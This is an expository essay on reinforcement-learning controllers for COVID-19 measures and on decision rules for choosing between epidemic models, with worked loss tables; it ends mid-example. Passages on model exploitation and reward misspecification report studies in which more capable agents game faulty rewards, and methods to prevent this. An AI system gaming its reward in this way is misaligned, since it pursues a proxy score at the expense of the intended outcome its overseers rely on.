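Since 2020, researchers have trained many programs to choose epidemic measures, nearly always in simulators, because they cannot train a program by trial and error on a real population. They can then test the policy in the model used to train it, in a different model, or in the real world, but most have used only the training model. Such a test cannot detect model exploitation, because the model errors that raised the policy's score in training raise it again in the test.

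### A simulated town

*Reinforcement Learning for Optimization of COVID-19 Mitigation Policies* (Kompella, Capobianco and colleagues, 2020) introduces PandemicSimulator, an agent-based model of a town of 1,000 people. Residents move each hour between homes, schools, shops, hair salons and a hospital with room for ten critically ill patients. Some break the rules. The learning algorithm acts as the government and receives test results and hospital numbers, but not the true number of infections. Each day it can raise, lower or keep the level of restrictions, from stage 0 (none) to stage 4 (the strictest).

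If n people are critically ill, the day's reward is

−0.4 × max((n − 10)/10, 0) − 0.1 × (stage/4)^1.5

with a small extra penalty for changing stage. Each patient above capacity costs 0.04 a day, so a day at stage 4 costs as much as two and a half such patients. Kompella and colleagues call their scale for the cost of restrictions arbitrary and say that real policymakers would need to use actual economic costs.

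After about a million training steps, the learned policy beat the best hand-written one across 30 simulated epidemics. The hand-written policy imposes stage 4 once ten people are infected, holds it for 30 days and then relaxes one stage every ten days. The learned policy also did well in a town of 10,000 people, and lost only a little reward when it could act just once a week. The result in the larger town shows that the policy does not depend on population size, but all these tests took place in PandemicSimulator, where the effect of each stage was whatever the programmers had assumed.

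The simulator was fitted to very little real data. Kompella and colleagues adjusted one parameter, the average rate at which people spread the virus, until deaths peaked after about 30 days, as they had in Sweden. Many combinations of parameters would give the same peak date, and a peak date in a country with few restrictions gives almost no information about the effects of stage 4. Kompella and colleagues present the policy as a proof of concept, and no government has used it.

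### Policies evolved against a learned predictor

Miikkulainen, Francon and colleagues (2020), in *From Prediction to Prescription*, trained a neural network on case counts and government measures from many countries. Apart from a correction for immunity, it predicts the daily growth factor of cases as

growth = (1 − g) × h

where h depends on growth over the past 21 days, and g, which lies between 0 and 1, depends on eight kinds of measure. The researchers prevented g from falling when a measure became stricter, so the network could not learn from noisy data that closing schools spreads the virus.

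A second network, the policy, sets the strictness of all eight measures. The researchers started with 250 random networks, used the predictor to score them, recombined the best with small random changes, and repeated this for 110 generations. Each policy had two scores, predicted cases and total strictness, both averaged over 180 days and 20 countries. This produced a range of policies that balanced the two scores differently, from which an official could choose.

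Miikkulainen and colleagues tested the predictor on 14 days of held-out data. Its forecast of a country's total cases over those two weeks was off by 42% on average, compared with 64% for the next-best method. They then searched for policies using 180-day forecasts, in which each day's prediction fed into the next, and scored the policies only with the predictor.

In a retrospective check starting from 16 March 2020, the predictor forecast far fewer cases in Italy under lockdown than occurred. Miikkulainen and colleagues suggest that Italians may have followed the rules less strictly at that point than people in the countries that supplied most of the data. A planner using this predictor in Italy would have overestimated how much a lockdown would reduce cases.

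Some evolved policies alternated each week between opening and partly closing workplaces. The paper describes this as a creative solution, and it may be, but the search would have favoured the same pattern if the predictor had underestimated how fast cases rebound. The predictor was trained on few examples of countries lifting restrictions, let alone lifting and reimposing them every week.

The same group, at the technology company Cognizant, then worked with XPRIZE, an organization that runs prize competitions, on a $500,000 Pandemic Response Challenge. According to XPRIZE's *Challenge Guidelines* (2020), teams first had to submit programs that predicted cases. The organizers scored the programs on data that arrived after the 22 December 2020 deadline, a sound test of forecasting.

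In the second phase, teams submitted policies covering 12 measures, and a standard predictor estimated their results over periods of up to 90 days. Teams had three weeks to refine their policies using the same predictor, so they could unintentionally fit a policy to the predictor's errors. The rules prohibited exploiting loopholes at the expense of real-world performance, but this is hard to avoid when a higher score can come from either a loophole or a good idea.

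A team from Valencia, Spain, and a team from Slovenia shared first place. XPRIZE reports that the Valencian team worked with its regional government to predict a major surge, and *Open Data Science to Fight COVID-19* (2022) describes this collaboration as real-world validation. Predicting a surge tests the predictor, but testing the recommended measures would require comparing outcomes with and without them.

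Meyerson, Francon and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking the Potential of Global Human Expertise*, trained a neural network to imitate each of the 169 policies from the challenge, then evolved the imitations for 100 generations. The new policies improved on about three-quarters of the best compromises among the imitations. Every score came from the challenge's reference predictor, which had also guided the evolution, although the abstract says the evaluation was based on real-world data. Searching longer against the same predictor will raise the scores whether the search finds better policies or exploits more of the predictor's errors.

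### Recent controllers

*On a Reinforcement Learning Methodology for Epidemic Control, with application to COVID-19* (Iannucci, Barmpounakis and colleagues, 2025) uses English intensive care data and a compartmental model with 14 groups, including vaccinated people and intensive care patients. The simulation covers 300 days from August 2020. Every ten days, a controller updates its estimate of how fast the virus spreads at each of four levels of restriction, from none to full lockdown, and then chooses one.

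One controller tightened restrictions as the number of intensive care patients crossed three thresholds. The other used Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation by trial and error. It ran thousands of simulations before every decision. The reward fell by one point per intensive care patient per day, by a weighted penalty for restrictions, and by a very large penalty if there were more than 5,000 patients. With the lowest of three weights on restrictions, both controllers led to fewer intensive care patients and a higher total reward than England's actual measures.

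They achieved this in the same 14-group model of England, which Iannucci and colleagues had fitted to intensive care data from the whole period. When the researchers checked the model by running it with the government's actual measures, it closely reproduced the real patient numbers, but these were the same numbers they had fitted it to.

The controllers had to learn the four transmission rates as they went along, but they had the right values for almost everything else, including how well vaccines worked. Iannucci and colleagues had even set two of the model's rates using data up to December 2020, which was four months after the controllers started.

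The model also assumed that transmission depended only on the level of restrictions and on immunity, but the more contagious Alpha variant spread through England that winter. Because the model did not include variants, the fitting procedure could account for the faster spread only by underestimating the effect of the restrictions then in force.

Iannucci and colleagues also tried a Q-learner that learned only from its 30 decisions in the simulated England, without first training in a model. It reacted late and did worse than the government. An epidemic involves too few decisions for this kind of learning, so planners depend heavily on simulators.

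In *Domain-Driven Metrics for Reinforcement Learning*, Gaur, Deshkar and colleagues (2025) simulated 1,000 people who decide for themselves whether to go out or wear a mask. Each week, a learning algorithm chose when to start a lockdown and how long to continue it, and did the same for vaccination drives in three age groups. It aimed to limit infections, hospital admissions and the number of households running short of supplies. The researchers added noise to some versions of the task, so that measures did not start exactly when ordered, infection counts were imprecise, or both.

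The rankings depended heavily on the supply of masks. One learner ranked first of eight when 800 people could have a highly effective mask, but sixth when only 100 could. The learner that had ranked last rose to second. Exploring widely also raised a learner's rank, so the rankings do not measure policy quality alone. Still, such large changes within one simulator are a reason to doubt that the same learner would rank first in another.

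Gaur and colleagues ran all their tests in that simulator. Random noise is also easier to plan for than a systematic error. Training can produce a policy that allows for lockdowns starting a day early as often as a day late, but training in the simulator cannot reveal whether every real lockdown is weaker than the simulated ones.

### How common independent tests are

Liu, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Empowering Epidemic Response*, searched the medical database PubMed for studies of reinforcement learning in infectious disease control published between 2020 and July 2025. They found 49 and reviewed 19. They describe only one of the 19, a Greek border-testing system, as a working deployment.

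The review lists each study's measures, aims and algorithm, but not the model used to test the policy, so it gives no exact count of independent tests. It reports that in most studies the researchers built their own simulator, with different population groups, parameters and data, which makes the results hard to compare. Liu, Liu and Liu call for shared benchmarks, which suggests that researchers don't routinely test their policies in one another's models, since that would already provide something close to a shared benchmark.

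### Why beating the historical policy is weak evidence

An optimizer that can choose the historical policy, or something very close to it, should at least match that policy in its own model. If the search works, the learned policy will usually outperform the historical one in that model, whether the model is right or wrong. Such a result therefore shows that the search works, but it is very little evidence about the real epidemic.

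Comparing the controllers with the government also favours the controllers, because the government had to act in the real epidemic, without the model and without knowing the reward by which researchers would later judge it. Iannucci and colleagues acknowledge that their improvement depends partly on the reward they chose. Their controllers could also jump between any two levels of restriction, while a real government may need to change restrictions more gradually.

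The SIR example shows that testing a policy only in its training model can miss how much less it would achieve if that model were wrong. In the model with R0 = 3, a complete lockdown on the best date for that model lowers the peak from 30% to 16%. If the disease is actually the one with R0 = 2, which early case counts cannot rule out, a lockdown on the same date lowers the peak only from 15% to 12%.

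### A stronger test

A better test would keep the models that train a policy apart from the models that judge it:

1. Researchers choose a cut-off date and train the policy in one model, using only the data that officials had by then, errors included. They then fix both the policy and the reward.
2. They score the policy in several models built by other teams. These should fit the early data about equally well but disagree about matters such as how people respond to restrictions. Nobody may use them for training or for choosing between policies.
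3. They score the historical policy and some simple rules in the same models, after tuning the rules on the same early data.
4. They publish the result for every model, because a good average can hide a disastrous result in one of them.
5. When later data arrive, they check how well each judging model predicts them under the measures that governments actually took, and repeat the scoring with the models that did well.

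The fifth step tests the models on later data, because the policy cannot be scored on that data directly. If the policy would have closed schools in October but the government kept them open, October's deaths do not show what closing them would have achieved. A model can also predict deaths well under the measures actually taken and still be wrong about the effect of different ones, as the dispute over Europe's first lockdowns showed. Regions that happened to do what the policy recommends would provide more direct evidence, but few will match a long schedule of measures.

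The XPRIZE challenge came close to this design. It had predictors from many independent teams that had already been scored on later data. The organizers could have kept several secret and scored each policy in all of them, which would have shown which policies did well only in the standard predictor.

Even this test would miss an error shared by all the evaluation models. It also works only once, because if researchers adjust the policy after seeing the results and test it again, the evaluation models gradually become training models.

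### Learning from real test results

In summer 2020, Greece had too few COVID-19 tests for every arriving traveller. A system called Eva decided whom to test at 40 points of entry. As Liu, Liu and Liu describe it, Eva sorted travellers into types by demographics and treated the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. Eva sent most tests to the types with the highest infection rates, but kept some for types with few results so far, in case their rates were higher than they seemed. Its reward was the number of asymptomatic infected travellers it found.

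Eva did not need a model of how an epidemic develops, because the result of each decision was known within days and thousands more travellers arrived the next day. A lockdown planner makes perhaps 30 decisions, and each one changes the state of the epidemic before the next.

Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues (2021) estimated in *Nature* that Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have with the same number of tests. They also estimated that it found 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as targeting travellers by their home countries' published epidemic statistics would have.

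Greece did not run a random testing programme for comparison, so the researchers reweighted Eva's results to estimate what one would have found. For example, if 200 travellers of type A and 800 of type B arrive and there are 100 tests, Eva might test 60 of type A and find 6 infections (10%), then test 40 of type B and find 1 (2.5%). Random testing would reach about 20 of type A and 80 of type B. At the same infection rates, it would find 2 + 2 = 4 infections, so Eva's total of 7 is 1.75 times as high.

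This calculation uses real infections, so an error in an epidemic model cannot inflate it. However, the travellers tested within each type must be representative of that type, and the calculation becomes unreliable if Eva tests very few travellers of one type. In the example, the rate for type B is based on a single infection. The estimate also measures only infections found at the border, not cases Eva prevented inside Greece.

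### When the reward is wrong

A policy can fail even in a perfect model if its reward leaves out something that matters. Scoring it in other models will not reveal this if they all use the same reward. The systems described above contain several possible errors of this kind:

- PandemicSimulator's reward counts critically ill patients only when they exceed the hospital's capacity. Deaths have no cost of their own.
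- Miikkulainen and colleagues measured the burden of restrictions by adding up their levels on a standard scale. Closing all but essential workplaces counts as 3, while limiting gatherings to ten people counts as 4. This may partly explain why their policies lifted other restrictions first and kept workplaces closed.
- In Iannucci and colleagues' reward, the daily cost of a lockdown rises the longer it lasts and resets when it ends. Three ten-day lockdowns with unrestricted breaks cost about a third as much as a single 30-day lockdown. If people find the repeated lockdowns just as hard, a controller could improve its score by splitting up lockdowns without making anyone better off.

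Researchers can make such choices easier to examine by varying them. The XPRIZE challenge scored policies under several random sets of costs for the 12 measures. One study in Liu, Liu and Liu's review valued a year of healthy life at $10,000, $50,000 and $100,000 in turn, which lets officials see how the recommended policy changes with that value.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, deliberately gave agents faulty rewards in PandemicSimulator and three other environments, then also scored them on the intended rewards. In the pandemic test, a faulty reward left out the political damage that restrictions can cause. Across the four environments, more capable agents, such as those with larger networks or more training, often did better on the faulty reward and worse on the intended one. In some cases behaviour changed abruptly above a certain level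 of capability, and the intended reward fell sharply. A trial with a smaller network might therefore not reveal the problem.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025), in *Correlated Proxies*, studied a remedy that keeps the new policy close to a trusted one. For an epidemic, the trusted policy could be an imitation of what governments have done before. A faulty reward may match the intended one well in the situations that the trusted policy usually leads to, and fail badly elsewhere. Their method therefore compares how often the two policies lead to each situation. If the new policy spends a share p of its time in a situation and the trusted policy a share q, the penalty is proportional to

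√( Σ (p − q)²/q )

where the sum covers every situation. Suppose there are only two, full hospitals and free beds, and hospitals are full on 1% of days under the trusted policy and 20% under the new one. The sum is 0.19²/0.01 + 0.19²/0.99 = 3.65, and its square root is 1.9. If the share of days with full hospitals rose from 50% to 69% instead, the square root would be only 0.38. The penalty is thus about five times as large for the same increase when the situation is one that the trusted policy rarely leads to.

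The more common method compares the actions that the two policies take in each situation. It can overlook small daily differences that lead to a very different epidemic. Laidlaw and colleagues found that, in four settings including the pandemic simulator, penalizing differences in the situations reached prevented reward hacking better than penalizing differences in actions.

The same penalty should also partly protect against errors in the transition model, which tend to be largest in situations with little data. But it discourages good changes to the trusted policy as well as bad ones, and its usefulness depends on how sound that policy is. In their experiments, the researchers had a complete statement of the intended reward, but officials would have to decide how strong to make the penalty without one.

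## Choosing when several models may be right

A planner who tests several options in several epidemic models may find that the models disagree about which option is best. When the data cannot yet show which model is right, the planner needs a rule for choosing an option, and different rules can lead to different choices even in a very small problem.

Suppose a government faces a new virus, and two models fit the early data equally well. In the mild model, the virus does little damage even if the government does nothing. In the severe model, a late response is a disaster. Each number in the table is the average loss in that model, combining deaths with the harm done by restrictions:

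| | Loss if the mild model is right | Loss if the severe model is right |
|---|---|---|
| Act early | 40 | 60 |
| Partial measures | 25 | 80 |
| Wait | 10 | 200 |

### Three rules and three choices

If the government thinks the severe model has a 10% chance of being right, it can choose the option with the lowest expected loss:

- Act early: 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 60 = 42
- Partial measures: 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 80 = 30.5
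- Wait: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 200 = 29

Waiting is narrowly the best option. This rule assumes that the government can give each model a probability, and the choice here is sensitive to the severe model's probability. Waiting is best below 11%, partial measures between 11% and 43%, and acting early above 43%. If the government estimates 10% when the right figure is 20%, it will wait, and its expected loss will be 12 higher than necessary. The opposite mistake raises expected loss by only 1.5.

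The worst-case rule, which the statistician Abraham Wald set out in 1950, chooses the option whose largest possible loss is smallest. The largest possible losses are 60 for acting early, 80 for partial measures and 200 for waiting, so the government acts early. The government has to list the models it considers possible, but the rule ignores how probable each one is. The government would act early even if the severe model had a one in a million chance of being right.

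Minimax regret also does not use probabilities. An option's regret in a model is its loss minus the lowest loss of any option in that model. The lowest losses are 10 in the mild model and 60 in the severe one.

| | Regret if mild | Regret if severe | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act early | 40 − 10 = 30 | 60 − 60 = 0 | 30 |
| Partial measures | 25 − 10 = 15 | 80 − 60 = 20 | 20 |
| Wait | 10 − 10 = 0 | 200 − 60 = 140 | 140 |

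Partial measures have the lowest maximum regret, although they are not the best option in either model. A government that uses this rule assumes that what matters is how far it falls short of what it could have achieved. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a review of theories of policy choice, interprets the maximum regret as the most compensation that a policymaker might have to pay.

The last two rules, which people sometimes confuse, differ in how they handle harm that nobody can prevent. Suppose the mild model also predicted 100 units of unavoidable loss, so that its column read 140, 125 and 110. The largest losses would then be 140, 125 and 200, and the worst-case rule would switch from acting early to partial measures. The regrets would stay the same, because the extra 100 cancels when the government compares options within a model. Expected losses would all rise by 90, so their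 order would not change.

### Aversion to unknown probabilities

Many people treat a known 10% chance differently from a guess of 10%. Daniel Ellsberg published the best-known illustration in 1961. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, yet most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice implies that red is more probable than black, and the second implies the opposite, so no single set of probabilities fits both. In each case, people choose the bet whose chances they know, a preference called ambiguity aversion.

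In 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed a rule that allows for it. The planner starts with a set of probabilities instead of one, finds each option's highest expected loss across the set, and chooses the option where this is lowest. Their main condition is that a planner who finds two options equally good should like a mixture of them at least as much. For example, splitting a stake between black and yellow gives a known two-in-three chance of winning half the prize. They proved that anyone whose choices meet this condition and a few others behaves as if using the rule.

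In the loss table, every option does worse in the severe model, so the highest expected loss always comes from the top of the range:

| Probability of the severe model | Act early | Partial measures | Wait | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 10% | 42 | 30.5 | 29 | Wait |
| 5% to 30% | 46 | 41.5 | 67 | Partial measures |
| 5% to 50% | 50 | 52.5 | 105 | Act early |
| 0% to 100% | 60 | 80 | 200 | Act early |

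The last row is Wald's rule, and the first is ordinary expected loss.

A wide range can mean either that the government knows little or that it is very cautious, and the rule does not distinguish the two. *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity* (Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, 2005) separates them. The planner gives each model a probability, which expresses belief, and transforms each model's expected loss with a function φ, whose increasing steepness expresses caution. The planner then averages the results using those probabilities.

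If φ squares the loss and the severe model keeps its 10% chance, the averages are:

- Act early: 0.9 × 40² + 0.1 × 60² = 1,800
- Partial measures: 0.9 × 25² + 0.1 × 80² = 1,202.5
- Wait: 0.9 × 10² + 0.1 × 200² = 4,090

The government now takes partial measures, although it still gives the severe model a 10% chance of being right. Suppose instead that one in ten similar viruses had turned out to be severe, and everyone agreed that the new one was like a random draw from them. The 10% would then be a known chance inside a single model, where waiting has an expected loss of 29. Each option would have only one expected loss, and squaring these losses would not change their order, so the government would wait. Klibanoff and colleagues show that the worst-case rule is the extreme version of their rule, with unlimited aversion to ambiguity.

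Their derivation relies on bets about which model is right, and such bets may never be settled. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, derive the same rule from choices between ordinary options. They study the case where the planner believes that enough data would reveal the right model. This may be reasonable for two values of R0, whose case curves eventually separate, but a government has to choose before they do.

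People's choices don't fit the theory neatly. In *Three layers of uncertainty and the role of model misspecification*, Aydogan, Berger and colleagues (2020) had people bet real money on the colours of cards in decks, and varied how much they knew about each deck. Between 22% and 41% of students, and just over a quarter of risk professionals, showed an aversion tied specifically to not knowing the right model. Another type of preference depended on how many stages of chance a bet had. Laboratory behaviour doesn't settle what a government should do, but these results are a reason not to assume that all citizens share one attitude to ambiguity.

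### The exponential rule

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted a related rule from robust control, the branch of engineering that designs controllers for machines whose behaviour is partly unknown. It scores each option by

(1/θ) ln E[exp(θL)]

where L is the loss, E is the average under the planner's best-guess probabilities, called the reference probabilities, and θ sets the degree of caution. Aydogan and colleagues note that this is the smooth rule with an exponential φ. With a reference probability of 10% for the severe model, the scores are:

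| θ | Act early | Partial measures | Wait | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 42.0 | 30.5 | 29.0 | Wait |
| 0.02 | 42.4 | 34.1 | 94.0 | Partial measures |
| 0.1 | 44.9 | 57.3 | 177.0 | Act early |

The choice changes at θ of about 0.001 and again at about 0.05. These values depend on the units in which the government measures losses. If the units were a tenth as large, every loss figure would be ten times as high, and θ would have to be a tenth as large to give the same choices.

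The same score has a second interpretation. Imagine an opponent who picks the probability q of the severe model to make the government's loss as high as possible, but pays a penalty for moving away from the reference probability p. The score equals

max over q of [ expected loss under q − (1/θ) D(q, p) ]

where D(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)). This quantity, the relative entropy, is zero when q equals p and grows as they move apart. A small θ makes the penalty heavy, so the opponent stays close to 10%. A very large θ makes it negligible, and the planner is back to the worst case.

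Setting the slope of the bracket to zero gives the opponent's choice:

q/(1 − q) = p/(1 − p) × exp(θ × gap)

The gap is the option's loss in the severe model minus its loss in the mild one. For waiting, the gap is 190. With θ = 0.02, the opponent multiplies the odds of the severe model by exp(0.02 × 190), or about 45, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into about 5 to 1.

| | Gap | Opponent's probability for the severe model |
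|---|---|---|
| Act early | 20 | 14% |
| Partial measures | 55 | 25% |
| Wait | 190 | 83% |

The opponent distorts the probabilities most for the option that depends most on the mild model being right, so the rule can help find weak points in a plan. If the government's plan looks bad only under absurd probabilities, it is fairly safe.

In *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification* (2023), Hansen and Sargent separate two doubts that this formula can express. A planner may trust each model but doubt the probabilities assigned to the models, as in the example above. A planner may also doubt the models themselves, in which case the opponent changes the probabilities of outcomes inside a model. Hansen and Sargent show that the axioms other theorists had offered for the exponential rule describe the first doubt, although the second doubt originally motivated the rule.

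Suppose that, in the mild model, waiting has a 95% chance of no loss and a 5% chance of a loss of 200, for an average loss of 10. A planner who distrusts the model and uses θ = 0.02 would count this as a loss of 65. If the model predicted a loss of exactly 10, the planner would still count it as 10. The method does not protect against outcomes the model rules out, because the opponent can only change the probabilities of outcomes that are possible in the model. A deterministic SIR model gives a single prediction, so the opponent has nothing to change unless the planner first adds randomness.

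### Advice to governments

Berger and colleagues applied four of these rules to their school-closure example, in which the best closure lasts 20 weeks, none or 10, depending on which of three models is right:

| Rule | Recommended closure |
|---|---|
| Expected value, with equal probabilities for the three models | 10 weeks |
| Smooth rule with a logarithmic φ | 12 weeks |
| Worst case over a set of probabilities | 13 weeks |
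| Worst model | 20 weeks |

In Berger and colleagues' example, the worst model is the one based on influenza, in which schools spread the virus most. But which model is worst depends on what the planner measures. If the planner measures the epidemic's total harm, the influenza model may well be the worst, and it favours the longest closure. They also mention the net benefit of closing schools as a possible measure. By that measure, the worst model for a closure of any length is the one in which closing schools achieves nothing, so the same rule would keep schools open.

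Minimax regret, which they did not include, gives the same answer under both measures. If each extra week costs a fixed amount more than the last, that answer is 10 weeks, which is halfway between the best lengths under the first two models and is the best length under the third.

Their paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in January 2021. It recommends that officials reach a tentative decision using whatever mixture of models, advice and intuition they have, then check whether a formal rule could justify it. If none could, that is a reason to reconsider. The paper does not prescribe a particular rule. It also recommends including a decision analyst among the government's advisers to help with this check. Modellers should publish their assumptions and parameter values along with honest ranges, and advisers should agree on a common scale for stating confidence,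 learning from the strengths and weaknesses of the one used in international climate reports.

Two researchers who co-wrote the paper add in IÉSEG's *Closing schools* (2021) that a formal rule can help a government defend its choices to a later inquiry. Hansen, another co-author, warns in Chicago Booth's *How to Make Rational, Transparent Pandemic Policy* against leaders who find one model that supports what they already wanted to do. In UChicago News's *How embracing uncertainty can help policymakers during a pandemic*, he also says that decision theory describes the trade-off between best guesses and bad outcomes but does not settle it.

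A government can abuse a choice of rules in the same way as a choice of models. The recommendations range from 10 to 20 weeks, so a minister could decide on 12 weeks first and then cite the smooth rule to justify it. The check would be stricter if the government had to name its rule and its degree of caution before it saw the results.

### Minimax regret and diversified policies

Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, prefers minimax regret when a planner has no credible probabilities. He mainly objects to what he calls incredible certitude, exact predictions that rest on limited data and unjustified assumptions. He and Francesca Molinari used testing data from spring 2020 to calculate the range of possible infection rates under assumptions he considers credible, such as a lower infection rate among untested people than among tested ones. They found that by 24 April, between 1.7%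 and 61.8% of people in New York had been infected, and between 0.6% and 47.1% in Italy. Manski therefore sees little basis for trusting policies that are optimal in one epidemic model.

When several models fit, scientists often choose the simplest. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) rejects this as a basis for policy. He knows of no serious reason to believe that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, and he argues that planners can choose reasonably without accepting any one theory.

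He also proposes that governments avoid putting all regions under the same policy. Suppose a country has 70 regions, each with the losses in the table, and infections do not cross their borders. If ten regions act early and 60 take partial measures, the average regret is

- (10 × 30 + 60 × 15)/70 = 17.1 if the mild model is right
- (10 × 0 + 60 × 20)/70 = 17.1 if the severe model is right

This division lowers the largest regret to 17.1, from 20 with partial measures everywhere. No other division does better, because moving a region to a stricter policy raises the first figure and moving one to a looser policy raises the second. Under the worst-case rule, every region would still act early. A planner minimizing expected loss would have every region wait, unless the regions could learn enough from one another to justify varying the policy.

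The second part of the proposal is to learn from the results. If the government assigns policies to regions at random, it can compare the regions' results to see what the policies do, as in a clinical trial. It can then move more regions to the policy that works better. Manski calls this adaptive diversification. It would produce direct evidence of the policies' effects, which records of past deaths often cannot provide.

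In May 2020, a *Washington Post* editorial called the variety of reopening policies in US states "a deadly game of trial and error". Manski replies that a uniform policy makes sense only if someone knows what it should be and that it suits every state. He admits that states do not choose policies at random, so comparing them is not a proper trial. He suggests that the federal government use incentives to encourage a useful mixture of policies, as it did for welfare programmes in the late 1980s.

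The assumption that infections don't cross borders is a more serious difficulty. If a region that takes partial measures exports infections to one that acted early, the regions' losses can't be added as they were in the example, and comparing the regions understates what early action achieves. Diversification is therefore easier to defend for islands, or for measures with mostly local effects, than for neighbouring cities. It also means that some people will live under the policy that proves worse, although a uniform policy could put everyone in that position.

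Minimax regret is easy to calculate for three options and two models. But in most theoretical work, the planner chooses a rule that turns future data into a decision, and must find that rule's largest regret over every process that might generate the data. According to *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play* (2025), researchers have exact solutions for very few such problems, so policymakers often cannot use minimax regret. The paper gives a numerical method for approximating the solutions.

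### Objections to the cautious rules

Worst-case choices depend on which models the planner includes, and adding a more pessimistic model can lead the government to do less. For example, the planner might add a third model in which the virus kills so many people that no measure helps and restrictions only add to the harm. The losses in this model might be 1,040 for acting early, 1,025 for partial measures and 1,010 for waiting. Every option has its largest loss in this model, so a planner following the worst-case rule would now wait, because waiting has the smallest of these losses.

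The obvious remedy is to include only models that the data cannot rule out. *Epidemic responses under uncertainty*, for instance, focuses on two unknowns for which early estimates exist, R0 and the share of infected people who die. Giving extreme models a low probability is not always enough. Under the exponential rule with θ = 0.02, the hopeless model would make the government wait even if its reference probability were one in a million, because the rule weights a loss of 1,000 so heavily. Minimax regret would still choose partial measures, because the regrets in the hopeless model are only 30, 15 and 0.

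In *Robust Policy in Times of Pandemic*, Van den End and Ben-Haim (2021) favour robust satisficing over planning for the worst case. The planner sets an acceptable loss, without having to identify the worst model, and chooses the option that stays within that limit under the widest range of conditions. If the government can accept an expected loss of 40, waiting meets the limit as long as the severe model's probability is at most 16%, and partial measures meet it up to 27%. Acting early meets it only if the probability is zero, so the government takes partial measures. With a limit of 60, acting early is acceptable at any probability, so the government acts early.

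Regret has a different weakness, since it depends on which options are on the list. Suppose an adviser adds a total closure of the country, with a loss of 100 in the mild model and 20 in the severe one. The lowest loss in the severe model drops from 60 to 20, which gives:

| | Regret if mild | Regret if severe | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act early | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| Partial measures | 15 | 60 | 60 |
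| Wait | 0 | 180 | 180 |
| Total closure | 90 | 0 | 90 |

The government switches from partial measures to acting early, even though it rejects the new option and the other three have not changed. A defender of minimax regret can answer that the new option gives the government relevant information, because it shows that much more of the loss in a severe epidemic could have been avoided than the government thought. This is convincing if the closure is feasible. If nobody could carry it out, the adviser has steered the decision by listing it. A government using this rule should therefore determine which options are feasible before anyone calculates regrets.

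Ambiguity aversion can also make a planner abandon a good plan. Suppose everyone agrees that the severe model has a 10% chance of being right. Next week, a survey will find either many past infections or few, with equal probability. Experts disagree about what the result will mean, because many past infections could show that the virus spreads fast or that it kills only a small share of the people it infects. After either result, the severe model's probability could be anywhere from 0% to 20%, as long as its probabilities after the two results average 10%.

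Before the survey, the best plan is to wait, whatever the survey finds. The overall chance that the severe model is right is exactly 10%, which gives waiting an expected loss of 29. Once the result arrives, a government using Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule faces a range of 0% to 20% for that chance and judges each option by the top of that range. The expected loss is then 48 for waiting, 44 for acting early and 36 for partial measures, so the government switches to partial measures whichever result it gets. Judged before the survey, this switch raises the expected loss from 29 to 30.5, so the government would prefer not to see the survey, even though it is free.

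There are several ways out, each with a cost:

- The government can commit itself in advance to ignoring the survey, if voters and later ministers will let it.
- It can widen its set of probabilities beforehand to include a 20% chance of the severe model after both results. It then takes partial measures from the start and never changes its plan, but it is allowing for an overall chance of 20% that everyone agreed was wrong. Hansen and Sargent (2022), in *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification*, warn that this kind of widening can leave a degenerate problem when the planner also worries about misspecification.
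- It can use the exponential rule for all its uncertainty at once, with a single set of reference probabilities. The rule minimizes the average of exp(θL), and a plan that minimizes an overall average also does so after each survey result. But the government must then treat known and guessed chances alike, which gives up the distinction that ambiguity aversion was meant to capture.

A Bayesian would say that this trouble is self-inflicted. Having no reason to favour either reading of the survey, a Bayesian keeps the severe model's probability at 10% after either result and continues to wait. Averaging the models also never makes free information harmful. If the government thinks 10% understates the danger, it can use a higher probability. At 25%, it would choose partial measures, the same choice the exponential rule gives at θ = 0.02. The Bayesian can also assign disasters a higher loss in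 the table instead of building caution into the rule.

Berger and colleagues answer that under this approach the planner must supply a probability, with no guidance on which one to adopt, and can't answer "I don't know". Manski adds that statisticians have proposed default probabilities for such cases but have never agreed on which to use. *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011) surveys the literature on beliefs that no single set of probabilities can express. The choice of probability matters in practice. Two advisers who put the severe model at 10% and 12% hardly disagree, and no early data could show which is right, but under the loss table one would wait and the other would take partial measures.

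*Objective and Subjective Rationality* suggests using both approaches in turn. One option is objectively better than another if its expected value is at least as high under every probability in the set. If that test doesn't settle a choice, the planner chooses the option with the best worst case. If advisers agree only that the severe model's probability is between 5% and 30%, the government can rule out early action without choosing a single probability, because partial measures are better throughout that range. Waiting is better than partial measures below 11% and worse above it, so the government needs the worst-case rule only for this choice, and the rule selects partial measures.

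## Robust planning over many steps

In the mild and severe models example, the government chose once among three options. A planner who decides every week faces the same doubt about the model at every step, and each choice affects which states come later. The robust Markov decision process extends worst-case choice to this setting. *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) and *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui) developed its theory independently, and journal versions of both followed in 2005.

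Instead of a single transition model, the planner has an uncertainty set for each state and action, P(s, a), which holds every distribution of the next state that the planner considers possible. The planner's equation becomes

V(s) = max over a of [ min over p in P(s, a) of ( r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′) V(s′) ) ]

An imaginary opponent sees the planner's action and picks the most harmful probabilities in the set. The planner takes the action that does best against this opponent.

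### Two steps by hand

Suppose infections are either low or high each week, and the government either stays open or imposes restrictions. A week that starts with low infections is worth 10 points, a week that starts with high infections is worth nothing, and restrictions cost 4 points. The planner's beliefs about the chance of high infections next week are:

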